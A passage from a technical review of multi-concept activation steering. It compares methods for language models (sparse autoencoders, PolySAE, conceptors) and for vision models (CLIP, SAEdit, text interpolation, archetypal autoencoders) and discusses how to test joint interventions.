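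Following a gradient also has a drawback for pure steering. A classifier learns to read concepts, and in the example with overlapping directions, an accurate linear reading of the first concept uses r₁ = (1, −0.58). Adding r₁ to the activation raises the first concept by 1.33 but lowers the second by 0.67. If both concepts are targets, each one's increase outweighs its unwanted decrease, and both rise equally. A concept that is not a target has no increase to offset the decrease.

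Another way to learn the attributes together is to tie each one to a particular feature while training the autoencoder. *Resilient Multi-Concept Steering in LLMs via Enhanced Sparse "Conditioned" Autoencoders*, presented at an ICML workshop in 2025, does this with labelled attributes such as toxicity and style, extending an earlier sparse conditioned autoencoder that handled one attribute. The experimenter therefore does not have to search for the right features after training. In the joint test, the extended version, M-SCAR, lowered toxicity and raised Shakespearean style at the same time. However, a label only determines when a feature should be active, and does not ensure that its decoder column changes only the labelled attribute. If most of the Shakespearean training texts were also polite, for instance, a feature could fit the style labels perfectly and still have a column that changes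 politeness.

### Combinations with a meaning of their own

The additive rule assumes that two concepts contribute to an activation independently. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, argue that this is wrong for many combinations. A text about Starbucks involves coffee and a star, but the company is more than the sum of the two. Their autoencoder has an ordinary encoder and adds two terms to the decoder:

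ẑ = b + Ws + λ₂B(s ⊗ s) + λ₃Γ(s ⊗ s ⊗ s).

The vector s ⊗ s contains the products sᵢsⱼ of every pair of features, and the last term does the same for triples. The matrices B and Γ assign each product its own direction, and λ₂ and λ₃ set how much these terms contribute. With 16,384 features, there are too many pairs to learn separately, so all interactions pass through a small shared space, usually of about 64 dimensions. This increases the size of the autoencoder for GPT-2 Small by only 3%.

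In such a decoder, the effect of a feature depends on which others are active. Raising features i and j together adds their two columns plus a third direction that neither would add alone. If language models combine concepts this way, adding two separately learned vectors would leave out that third direction.

Some evidence suggests that the learned interactions are meaningful. Their strength was almost unrelated to how often the two features occurred together (a correlation of 0.06). GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 interactions for how well they matched a concept composed of both features, and about 12% scored above 0.9. But the reconstruction error gives little evidence that these terms are necessary for representing activations. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero turns PolySAE into an ordinary autoencoder, so the extra terms should lower the error if they capture something the linear part misses. In 12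 comparisons across four language models, the error fell in three, stayed the same in two and rose in seven, mostly by small amounts.

Koromilas and colleagues tested steering on 27 composed concepts, writing 12 prompts for each. For each prompt, they added the sum of two decoder columns at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and recorded how highly the model ranked a target word. In one example, the prompt was about a controversial cross-border pipeline, the columns were "Canada" and "oil", and the target word was "Keystone". PolySAE's columns improved the target word's rank in 230 of the 324 cases and worsened it in 3. When the results were averaged by concept, PolySAE's columns did better than an ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of the 27 concepts.

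The steering vector in this test is wᵢ + wⱼ, taken from the linear part of the decoder without the interaction direction. The test therefore suggests that training with interaction terms produces better linear columns, which work well when added together, but it does not test steering with the interactions themselves. The columns also had a higher cosine similarity with a difference-of-means vector for the composed concept (0.37 compared with 0.31), although 14 of the 27 comparisons were ties.

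Steering toward a composed concept also differs from controlling two concepts separately. Steering toward the composed concept succeeds if "Keystone" becomes more likely. Someone who wants a text to be in French and about a woman needs both properties to appear, and wants to be able to change either one without changing the other.

### Conceptors and the meaning of "and"

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, represent a concept as a filter on the whole activation. From 100 pairs of sentences that show the two poles of a concept, such as positive and negative sentiment, they compute the matrix R, which is the average of the products zzᵀ over all 200 activations. The conceptor is

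C = R(R + η⁻²I)⁻¹.

The conceptor C multiplies the component of the activation z along each principal direction of R by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is close to 1 if the training activations are large in that direction and close to 0 if they are small, and the constant η sets the boundary between large and small. Steering replaces z with a multiple of Cz or with a weighted average of z and Cz.

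Filters can be combined with the operations of logic:

NOT C = I − C,

C₁ AND C₂ = (C₁⁻¹ + C₂⁻¹ − I)⁻¹,

C₁ OR C₂ = NOT (NOT C₁ AND NOT C₂).

When two conceptors have the same principal directions, the formulas apply to each direction separately. If one conceptor has a factor of 0.9 in a direction and the other 0.5, AND gives 1/(1/0.9 + 1/0.5 − 1) = 0.47 and OR gives 0.91. If the second factor is only 0.05, AND gives 0.05, so AND keeps a direction only if both concepts use it.

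This is almost the opposite of what joint steering requires. Under the additive rule, two perpendicular concepts are the easiest to change together, but the AND of their conceptors would filter out nearly everything. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues recognise this and chose two pairs of concepts to show the difference. Political leaning and sentiment overlap by about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and attitudes to abortion and to LGBTQ rights overlap by about 0.50. They did not evaluate OR, which keeps the directions of both concepts and seems closer to what an experimenter would want for an unrelated pair.

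They tested the combinations on Gemma-2-2B with 300 multiple-choice questions per pair. Each question had four answers, one related to both concepts, one to each concept alone, and one to neither. For politics and sentiment, AND raised the average probability of the answer related to both from 0.26 to 0.32, but the model did not choose this answer more often. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, the probability rose from 0.29 to 0.34. This increase is about as large as the effect of each single conceptor on its own answer, which was 0.05 for abortion and 0.04 for LGBTQ rights.

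Combining one concept with the negation of the other gave clearer results. The filter for abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights raised the answer about abortion alone from 0.20 to 0.27 and lowered the answer about LGBTQ rights alone from 0.31 to 0.22. A sum of vectors with a negative weight can do something similar, and comparing the two methods would have shown whether the logical operations add anything.

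Because each conceptor uses both poles of its concept, it makes a topic more prominent without choosing a side, so it cannot make a text positive and conservative, for example. It may also capture more than the concept it is named after. In the geometric analysis, the sentiment conceptor for Gemma-2-2B retained the equivalent of 196 directions, out of the at most 200 that its 200 training sentences can span. At that setting, the conceptor keeps almost everything in those sentences, including their vocabulary and style.

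Conceptors did damage the text less often. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted a setting as degenerate if its answers were on average more than twice as long as normal. This happened in 58% of the settings in which they added the concept's average activation, and in 30% when they first subtracted the average for random sentences. It happened in 13% of the settings that used the weighted average of z and Cz, but in 38% when they replaced z by a multiple of Cz, which steered more strongly. All these settings steered a single concept, so they do not show how much more damage a combination causes.

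### Fixed sums, gates and joint learning compared

| Method | Concepts moved together | Evidence on the cost of moving several |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separate vectors (Kang and colleagues) | 2 or 3 | Compared with prompting; scores for one and several attributes combine different quantities |
| Gates for each token (Nguyen and colleagues) | 3 to 5 | A fourth task lowered the first three by 0.32% on average |
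| Gradient of a joint classifier (Oozeer and colleagues) | Up to 3 | The highest possible score falls as targets are added |
| Sum of two PolySAE columns (Koromilas and colleagues) | 2 features, 1 composed concept | Compared with no steering and an ordinary autoencoder |
| AND of conceptors (Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues) | 2 | About the same gain in probability as single conceptors for the overlapping pair |

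None of these methods comes with a proof that it recovers the true concept directions. Koromilas and colleagues mention identifiability as a reason for making the axes of their interaction space perpendicular and equal in length. This constraint does not show that any feature corresponds to a single true concept.

A fixed sum needs the least training of these approaches and is the only one to which the additive rule applies directly. An experimenter can add or remove a concept without retraining, and can check each vector separately. However, the sum cannot correct a direction that mixes concepts, and it applies the same change whether or not a concept is already present.

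Gates address this second weakness. If every θₜ is a pure concept direction, the change to each token involves only the intended concepts, whatever the gate values. Identified decoder columns could therefore replace the learned vectors in MAT-Steer, so that training would only set the gates, but nobody appears to have tried this. The final rescaling would still weaken every other concept somewhat, as in the example with an activation of length 10.

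Joint learning can in principle handle concepts that interact, because the change for two targets need not be the sum of the changes for each alone. But side effects are harder to trace to one concept, and adding a concept requires retraining the classifier. The published comparisons do not show which approach is best, because each group used different attributes, models and measures. MAT-Steer has the strongest results for improving several attributes at once, but its advantage over a fixed sum of equally well-trained vectors is uncertain.

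### How to test a joint intervention

A joint test should start with each vector alone, because many fail even then. If one vector has no effect alone, a failed combination does not show whether the vectors interfere with each other. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), which evaluates difference-of-means steering on 36 datasets, cites earlier findings that steering is often unreliable and sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors work better when the activations of positive and negative examples are more clearly separated. An experimenter can check this separation before generating any text.

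The next step is to compare four conditions on the same prompts: no steering, each vector alone, and both together. Suppose the share of French answers is 2% without steering, 90% with the language vector, 3% with the gender vector and 72% with both. The language vector raises the share by 88 points alone and by 69 points alongside the gender vector, a reduction of 19 points. The same calculation for gender may give a very different reduction. In this comparison, each vector should keep the strength it had alone, although a later search may find a better pair of strengths.

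To find the cause of such a loss, the experimenter can replace the gender vector with random vectors of the same length. If the share of French answers again falls to about 72%, the total change is probably too large. If the share stays near 90%, the conflict is specific to the gender vector, which may be mixed with language or may interact with it in later layers. To help distinguish these two explanations, the experimenter can measure how much the gender vector affects language when used alone. In this example, the effect is only one point.

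Each answer also needs to be scored on both concepts, because the intervention succeeds only when both appear in the same answer. If 80% of answers are in French and 80% describe a woman, the share that do both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

An experimenter should list in advance the concepts that steering is meant to leave unchanged, including those that often occur with the targets. If the targets are language and gender, the list might include formality, age and occupation. Mueller and colleagues measured side effects on such concepts for single features. Their method extends to pairs, but the side effects of two vectors can add up or cancel. The experimenter should measure them for each vector alone as well as for the sum, because side effects that cancel will reappear as soon as someone changes one of the two strengths.

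For sparse shift autoencoders, a more direct test of the additive rule is possible with the kind of words that Joshi and colleagues already use. Take the activations of "bull", "cow" and their French translations "taureau" and "vache". If language and gender are linear and do not interact, then

z(vache) − z(taureau) − z(cow) + z(bull) = 0.

This checks the assumption without any learned vector. With real activations the result will not be exactly zero, but it should be short compared with the difference between "bull" and "cow". The experimenter can then start from z = z(bull), add the columns for French and female, and compare the result with the target z̃ = z(vache):

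‖z + α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ − z̃‖ / ‖z − z̃‖.

The ratio is 1 without steering and 0 if the sum reaches the target exactly. Unlike the cosine used in the single-concept tests, it uses the unsteered activation as a baseline. The strengths α₁ and α₂ should come from other word pairs that each change only one concept, because fitting them to the joint target could hide a failure of additivity.

Matching activations do not guarantee readable text, so fluency checks should detect repeated phrases and grammatical errors in the target language, and a separate score should measure whether the answer still responds to the prompt. These scores should be reported with the joint success rate for every combination of strengths, because a pair of vectors that works at moderate strength may fail at a slightly higher one. The unsteered model should also be given the same prompts with a plain request for both properties.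 Steering language and conciseness generally failed to beat this baseline.

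## Changing several concepts at once in vision models

An experimenter can also add several steering vectors to a vision model's activations, and their effects sum under the same assumptions as in a language model. What counts as changing a concept depends on the kind of model and on where the vectors are added.

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The image encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a token. An extra token, called CLS, collects information about the whole image. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's vector with the text vectors of the candidate labels. Steering changes activations inside the image encoder while the image itself stays the same. A concept counts as changed if CLIP then gives the labels different probabilities.

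A vision-language model passes an encoded image and a written prompt to a language model, which writes an answer. Experimenters usually add steering vectors in the language model's layers, so they count a concept as changed if the answer changes.

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. A text encoder turns the prompt into one embedding per token, and the denoising network uses these embeddings at every step. The experimenter can steer the model by adding a vector to the text embeddings or to activations inside the denoising network, then look at the picture to see whether the concept changed. If the steered and unsteered pictures start from the same noise, they should differ only in the intended attribute, so many side effects are visible.

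### Suppressing features in CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders with 49,152 features on each layer of a small CLIP model. A typical image patch activated 300 to 700 features, compared with 20 to 50 for a token in GPT-2. Having more active features makes the true concepts harder to recover. Compressed sensing requires roughly K log(n/K) measurements to recover K active features out of n, which is about 1,500 for 300 active features and 3,000 for 700, but the activation has only 768 entries. However, the number of active features depends partly on the sparsity penalty, so it may exceed the number of concepts in the patch.

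To measure a feature's effect, Joseph and colleagues set it to a high value in all patches and recorded how CLIP's probabilities shifted over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. They squared the change for each word, added up the squares and averaged over images. The score is close to 1 if all the probability moves to one word and about 0.1 if it spreads evenly over ten. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word, as a "dragon" feature did. But the score doesn't depend on what the words mean, so, as Joseph and colleagues point out, a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally can score as well as one that promotes two related words.

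They also report that a quarter of the features gave access to about 550 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the model's own neurons. This advantage comes from the size of the dictionary. If the neurons are the 768 entries of the activation, a quarter of them is 192, which works out to about one word for every four neurons, compared with one for every 22 features.

In the more practical tests, Joseph and colleagues removed features to stop CLIP from relying on a misleading cue. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, hair colour is correlated with gender and can mislead a gender classifier. They set to zero every feature that was clearly more active on blond people than on others. For the combination of gender and hair colour with the most errors, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.1% at the best layers. All the published scores for this group are multiples of 1/180, so it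 probably contains 180 images, which would make the gain six images. On pictures of birds against misleading backgrounds, accuracy in the worst group rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%.

Written words can also mislead CLIP. A photograph of another object with "tiger" written across it may be classified as a tiger. Removing 495 features connected with writing raised accuracy on three sets of such images from 0.66 to 0.72, 0.63 to 0.67 and 0.54 to 0.79, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.7 percentage points. An earlier defence, which adds a learned token to the text prompt, scored 0.73, 0.66 and 0.83. The autoencoder alone beat it only on the second set, by 0.01, so the claim of state-of-the-art performance holds for the autoencoder alone only on that set.

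Each of these interventions changes hundreds of features at once but targets a single concept, such as writing. Joseph and colleagues did not suppress hair colour and writing together to see whether the two interventions interfere. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers only the CLS token in CLIP's last layer. It reports higher classification accuracy on three datasets in a larger CLIP model, though accuracy rose less than in a smaller model. Higher accuracy shows that steering helped with the task, but not which concepts it changed.

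### Many features, two directions

In *DACO*, Luo, Yang and colleagues start with 15,661 named concepts from WordNet, a lexical database, and search a large collection of captioned images for 50 examples of each. Their ranking depends on the product of two similarities, one between the concept's name and the caption and the other between the name and the image. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same average as 0.5 and 0.5 but a much smaller product, so an example ranks highly only if both its caption and its image fit the concept.

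The vector for a concept is the difference between the language model's mean activations on 50 examples of the concept and on 50 poorly matching ones, taken at the last input token in the model's layers. Because the matching is loose, the vector for "bomb" may also represent smoke, fire and damaged buildings.

These vectors serve as the starting columns of a sparse autoencoder's decoder, which training then adjusts. Another model rates the concepts as desirable or undesirable for the task, in this case making answers safer. Luo and colleagues average the vectors of the top-rated concepts in each group and assign a decoder column to a group if it lies close enough to that group's average. With s for the code of the current activation, the steering step is

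ẑ = z + Wĉ,

where ĉₖ is −sₖ for an undesirable feature, 0.7 for a desirable one and 0 for all others. Undesirable features lose whatever strength they had, while every desirable feature receives the same boost.

One intervention can therefore change many features, but the selection rule limits which changes it can make. Luo and colleagues accept columns with a cosine distance of up to 0.11 from the average. If this is the usual one minus the cosine, every accepted column lies within about 27 degrees of the average, and so does any sum of such columns with positive weights. The intervention then adds roughly one "desirable" direction and removes roughly one "undesirable" direction. Reducing violence and increasing formality independently would require a separate group of columns for each. Luo and colleagues mention using several averages per group, which would be a step towards this, but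 they chose one to save computation.

Their dictionary places related concepts near each other. Of the 1% of concepts rated most desirable, 72.3% had a nearest neighbour in the same group, compared with about 1% by chance. This clustering helps to label a column approximately, but it does not show that the column changes only the labelled concept.

### Editing a picture through its prompt

In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) leave the denoising network alone and edit the text embeddings. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the output of T5, a text encoder that several image models share. To find the direction for laughing, they encode "a woman" and "a woman laughing" and take, for every feature, its largest value over the tokens of each prompt. Call these values pₖ for the first prompt and qₖ for the second. They then compute

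Rₖ = qₖ / (pₖ + ε)

and keep the features whose ratio exceeds a chosen fraction of the highest one.

This rule strongly favours features that were inactive in the first prompt. With ε = 0.001, a feature that rises from 0 to 1 has a ratio of 1,000, while one that doubles from 0.5 to 1 has a ratio of about 2. The direction can therefore miss features that were already active and become stronger. It also leaves out features that should weaken, as "old" presumably should when the edit is "young". To make the direction more reliable, Kamenetsky and colleagues repeat the procedure with 100 pairs of prompts and extract the main direction that the results share.

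They multiply the resulting vector d by a strength ω, add it to the code of the token for the person to be edited, and decode. The decoder is linear, so the edit changes the embedding by ωWd, which is usually a sum of several decoder columns. Two edits can go into the same token, as when one person gains a smile and glasses, or into different tokens, as when the woman in a picture laughs while the man beside her grows old. With separate tokens, the two vectors are never added together in a single activation, but the denoising network still takes both embeddings as input, so one edit could affect the other person.

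These combined edits look clean in the published pictures, but Kamenetsky and colleagues measured only single edits, 432 in total, on 63 generated pictures of people. In a user study with 390 comparisons, participants preferred SAEdit overall in 70% to 71% of comparisons with three of its competitors and in 93% of those with the fourth, FluxSpace, which changes activations inside the denoising network.

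Part of this success comes from timing. Early denoising steps determine a picture's layout and later steps determine its details, so Kamenetsky and colleagues apply the edit weakly at first and more strongly later. Without this schedule, making a woman look angry also changed her hair colour, her necklace and the texture of her dress. The same direction left those details unchanged when the schedule was used. A direction that affects other concepts can therefore still produce a picture in which only the intended concept changes.

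In the known failures, adding a beard to a woman turned her into a man, and making a dog green gave it a cartoon-like appearance. Kamenetsky and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder cannot separate concepts that are entangled in the image model. But the beard vector might encode only the beard, and the denoising network might add a man's face because its training data included few bearded women. Measuring gender in the edited text embedding, before any denoising, would help distinguish these explanations. The benchmark does not help because it applies the beard edit only to men.

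### Two vectors for the same smile

Ekin and Gandelsman (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering*, make comparable edits without an autoencoder. They use a language model to write 100 pairs of prompts, such as "a portrait of a sad person" and "a portrait of a happy person". They then take the difference of means over the tokens that express the attribute and add it to selected tokens of a new prompt.

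The prompts affect which concepts the vector changes, as with contrastive pairs in language models. When the prompts for age mostly paired young women with old men, the vector for "old" also changed gender. Neutral wording and averaging only over words such as "young" and "old" reduced this side effect.

On the image model Flux, Ekin and Gandelsman compared their method with SAEdit. Edit success is the increase in a visual question-answering model's score for the requested attribute, and distance measures how different the edited picture looks from the original:

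| Type of edit | SAEdit: success | SAEdit: distance | Text interpolation: success | Text interpolation: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local (such as smile or age) | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Global (such as winter or night) | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Style (such as anime or cartoon) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

SAEdit changed the pictures less and was less successful at making the intended edits, especially for style. It may have been at a disadvantage because Ekin and Gandelsman had no instructions for building its prompt pairs and asked a language model to imitate the published examples instead.

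They then compared the two methods' steering vectors and found a cosine similarity of 0.03 for "smile" and −0.01 for "anime". T5 embeddings in this model have 4,096 entries, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016, so the two methods' vectors were hardly more similar than chance would predict. Ekin and Gandelsman conclude that there are several valid ways to construct an effective steering vector.

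The result for "smile" supports this, because both methods succeed at local edits of this kind. The evidence from "anime" is weaker, because SAEdit hardly changed the style of pictures. Its vector may differ only because the edit did not work.

Different directions can thus produce the same visible edit, and a successful edit does not show that the experimenter has found a unique direction for the concept. Nor do the cosines show that no such direction exists. Suppose the first coordinate represents smiling, and the two vectors are

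v₁ = (0.17, 0.99, 0) and v₂ = (0.17, 0, 0.99).

The two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.03, yet adding either with weight 6 raises smiling by about 1. If the other two coordinates have little visible effect, both edits look the same. Venkatesh and Kurapath made a similar argument about text generated by language models.

If there is one true direction for smiling, however, at least one of the two vectors must be about 44 degrees or more from it, because their cosine corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees. If the vectors had been identified up to scale, they would be parallel.

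The invisible parts matter more when the experimenter combines edits. In the example, each vector moves the embedding by almost 6 in a direction unrelated to smiling. If a vector for glasses has an unrelated part of the same size, the two together move the embedding by about 8.4 in unintended directions. The denoising network may work at 6 and fail at 8.4. These directions may also affect properties that the first test picture could not show, such as clothing style in a close-up of a face.

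The vectors probably differ partly because the two groups built them differently. Text interpolation subtracts a sad or neutral face from a smiling one at the attribute word, while SAEdit collects newly active features from the whole prompt. These differences would not matter if both methods recovered the true direction.

### Dictionaries that agree between runs

Good edits may not single out a direction, and comparing training runs may not either, because different runs can learn different directions. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found this instability in vision models, as others had in language models. On DINOv2, a large image model, the matched columns of ordinary TopK autoencoders trained from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.54.

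Their remedy requires each decoder column to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. To make this practical, they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters and average the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version lets each column deviate slightly from such an average. It raised the agreement to 0.93 and reconstructed the activations almost as well as TopK, explaining 89.3% of their variance compared with 89.5%.

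Fel and colleagues attribute the improvement to geometry, since the columns can no longer point away from the data. But they also standardise the activations, which normally makes their average zero. Weighted averages can then point in every direction in which the data vary, provided they are short enough, so the constraint limits a column's length more than its direction. Shared starting points may be a simpler explanation for some of the agreement. In the published pseudocode, every column starts at a cluster centre instead of a random position, so runs that used the same centres also began with the same dictionary.

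Since stable columns can still be mixtures, Fel and colleagues also built a test of recovery called a soft identifiability benchmark. They made twelve sets of images. Each image was a collage of four different objects, such as gems, drawn from a collection of 9 to 20. They passed the images through four large pretrained vision models and gave each autoencoder as many features as there were objects in the collection. For each object, they looked for the feature and threshold that best predicted whether the object was present in an image.

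The average accuracy was 0.81 to 0.83 for TopK, depending on the vision model, and about 0.95 to 0.96 for both archetypal versions. Always answering "absent" would be correct 80% of the time when each picture contains four of 20 possible objects, and 56% of the time when it contains four of nine. TopK's score may therefore overstate how much it learned, which makes the archetypal autoencoders' lead more impressive.

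This experiment provides evidence, but not a proof, that a method can separate known concepts in large vision models. It tests when a feature is active, not the effect of adding its decoder column. The benchmark also doesn't require a one-to-one assignment, so the same feature may be the best match for two objects.

In a separate test, Fel and colleagues compared decoder columns with the weights a classifier uses to recognise each class. For the largest dictionaries on one vision transformer, the average best cosine similarity rose from 0.29 with TopK to 0.50 with the relaxed archetypal version. A cosine of 0.50 is still an angle of 60 degrees, and a classifier's weights are directions for reading a concept rather than changing it.

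### Where the proof for pairs began

The idea of learning from pairs with unknown differences comes from research on images. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), Locatello and colleagues studied pairs of images that share at least one underlying factor, such as an object's shape, colour or position. The model is trained on both images without labels for which factors changed. Locatello and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, knowing how many factors changed is enough to recover the separate factors.

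In practice, their method does not need that number either. It encodes both images, treats the entries of the code that differ least as unchanged, and replaces each of these with a value shared by the two images before decoding. This penalises codes that mix factors. If a pair changes only in colour but two entries each mix colour with shape, both entries change, and sharing either one makes the reconstruction worse. In experiments on several benchmark datasets with known factors, such pairs were enough to learn separate factors reliably.

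Locatello and colleagues trained a nonlinear encoder and decoder on the images, whereas the sparse shift autoencoder applies affine maps to a trained model's activations.

Of the vision methods described here, only learning from paired images has been proven to recover the underlying factors. There is strong evidence that archetypal autoencoders are stable and some evidence that they separate known objects. The mathematical results about them cover stability, rank and closeness to the data, but not recovery of the true directions. SAEdit and text interpolation have produced good edits, and the work on CLIP and DACO has produced useful changes in classifications and answers.

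The proof for sparse shifts doesn't rely on anything specific to language models, so an experimenter could apply the method to the T5 embeddings that control image generation. Pairs of prompts could differ in varying combinations of smile, age and glasses. If the assumptions held, separate training runs would have to produce parallel columns for "smile". The experimenter could then measure how much of that direction the SAEdit and interpolation vectors contain. Adding the columns for smile and glasses to the same token would test whether purer directions also make better combined edits.
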